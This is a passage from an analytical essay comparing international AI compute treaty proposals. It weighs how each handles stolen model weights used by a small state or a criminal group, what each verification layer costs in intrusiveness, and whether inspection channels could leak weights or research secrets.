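| Chip-stock cap alone | Attempts to buy chips above the ceiling | Growth beyond 10,000 chips, which makes large runs slow | 200,000 copies at work |
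| MIRI draft | Large training or post-training on declared chips | Large post-training and unapproved chip transfers | Ordinary use of the model |
| Miotti or Aguirre | Unlicensed large runs | Very little, if the speed limit is 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s | 200,000 copies at work |
| Plan A | Large-scale use on declared chips | Large-scale use, to about 2,000 copies on hidden chips | Hidden use and a few answers from declared chips |

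A chip-stock cap is more effective here than against the large rival. At 40% of rated speed, 10,000 H100s need nearly ten months for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the state can't buy more chips to speed this up. The state can still fine-tune the model within hours. A speed limit of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s has no effect because all the state's chips together reach only a tenth of it.

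Plan A reduces the number of copies a hundredfold in this example, but 2,000 copies could still carry out serious cyberattacks. This reduction also assumes that the state has joined the treaty. If it hasn't, inspectors can't put taps in its data centres, and the treaty has to rely on controlling its supplies.

The MIRI draft is fairly strong on that point. It presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and members could also refuse to rent them chips. A small state outside the treaty would then have to rely on the chips it already had, smuggle in more, or join the treaty.

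### Theft by a criminal group

Now suppose the thief is a criminal group with 16 H100s, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. The group can run 320 copies of the stolen model and has no interest in training a competitor to it.

| Treaty | What inspectors could detect | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run cap alone | Almost nothing | Large training that the group doesn't need | All use of the stolen model |
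| Chip-stock cap alone | Perhaps the purchase of the chips | The number of chips in the country, not the group's share | All use of the stolen model |
| MIRI draft | Perhaps an attempt to gather more than 16 chips | Growth beyond the exempt size | Use on the exempt chips |
| Miotti or Aguirre | With Miotti's identity checks, perhaps suspicious rentals | Access to rented chips | Use on the group's own chips |
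| Plan A | Large-scale use on rented, audited chips | The choice of chips on which the group can run the model | Use on the group's own chips |

All the treaties do badly in this case because the group needs so little hardware. The MIRI draft leaves groups of that size unmonitored, although it calls for states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales so they can detect larger groups.

Rules on rented chips help somewhat. A criminal group would often prefer to rent chips for a few days, and Miotti's identity checks or Plan A's approved list would make this riskier. The group would then have to buy or steal its own, which leaves a physical trail for the police. But once it has chips, a treaty offers little protection. The only strong defence against such a group is to stop the weights from leaking.

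### The cost of each layer

Requiring approval for training runs affects few people, mainly AI developers, but it is very intrusive for them because inspectors read their code and data. A chip registry affects more companies but reveals less about each. Ordinary people would hardly notice a registry because their phones and laptops are too cheap to contain an H100, which *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* prices at $40,000.

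Moving chips into monitored sites costs more because some owners would have to transport their equipment and rent space. Scher and colleagues note that the US government might also have to compensate private owners if it took their chips. The number of inspections needn't be unprecedented. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras, while the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least 10 MW. There are also many thousands of smaller data centres, so the inspectorate needs the power to combine sites.

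Monitoring what the chips do requires new equipment. In a summary of the case for Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars. Even $10 billion would be only about 1.5% of what America's biggest technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. The delay may be a more serious problem. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology will take one to two years, and Harack thinks states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

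A treaty signed before then would be much more disruptive. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. The MIRI draft has the same fallback. A simple chip-stock cap avoids this problem because inspectors only have to count the chips.

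Approving models is the most intrusive layer because it gives governments power over what software anyone may run on a large group of chips. A government could misuse that power to block competitors or models that criticise it. Scher and colleagues concede that centralised chips and monitoring could help authoritarian rulers, but they consider an uncontrolled race to superintelligence the greater danger. Their draft needs less power over software than Plan A does because it mostly checks for training.

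Random checks also affect users' privacy. If a billion people each send ten requests a day, checking one in a million would send 10,000 requests a day to the sealed rooms. The computers there could report only whether each answer matched, without showing anyone the text. Enforcing rules on how people use a model would require software to read and judge the requests, which is more intrusive and more prone to error.

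### Whether inspection creates new leaks

Every inspection system gives someone additional access to a data centre, and a rival could exploit that access. The sealed room is the most obvious danger because it contains the weights and the users' requests, and at least some of its computers must be ones the foreign inspectors trust.

Its designers would control every connection. Inspectors' requests would enter through a one-way link, and results would leave through the data centre owner's equipment, so the owner could confirm that they contained only what the parties had agreed. One estimate is that physical isolation could cut secret leaks to about a kilobit per second for less than 1% of a data centre's cost. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. Researchers have compressed models sixteenfold with little loss of ability, and a model compressed that much would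 leak in about 16 years.

The same connection could leak a new algorithm in less than three minutes, because a 20,000-character description takes up about 160,000 bits and the link carries a kilobit per second. Human inspectors can also simply remember the idea. The equipment may therefore protect weights quite well, but it can't offer the same assurance for research secrets.

Inspection equipment could make the weights safer if it forced owners to reduce their outside connections. But a limit designed to prevent training is far too loose to prevent theft. For theft to take decades, as Plan A intends, the connection would have to be about 6,000 times slower than the 10 megabytes per second suggested earlier for links between racks.

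The MIRI draft creates a different risk because its register shows both powers where the chips are. Scher and colleagues want concentrated sites partly because other states could disable them more easily after a violation. Knowing the chips' locations would also help a state planning sabotage or theft.

Leaked methods would do less harm under Plan A, which makes companies publish most of them, than under the MIRI draft, which restricts research. An inspector who learned a forbidden method and leaked it could weaken that draft's training limits everywhere, even if nobody stole any weights.
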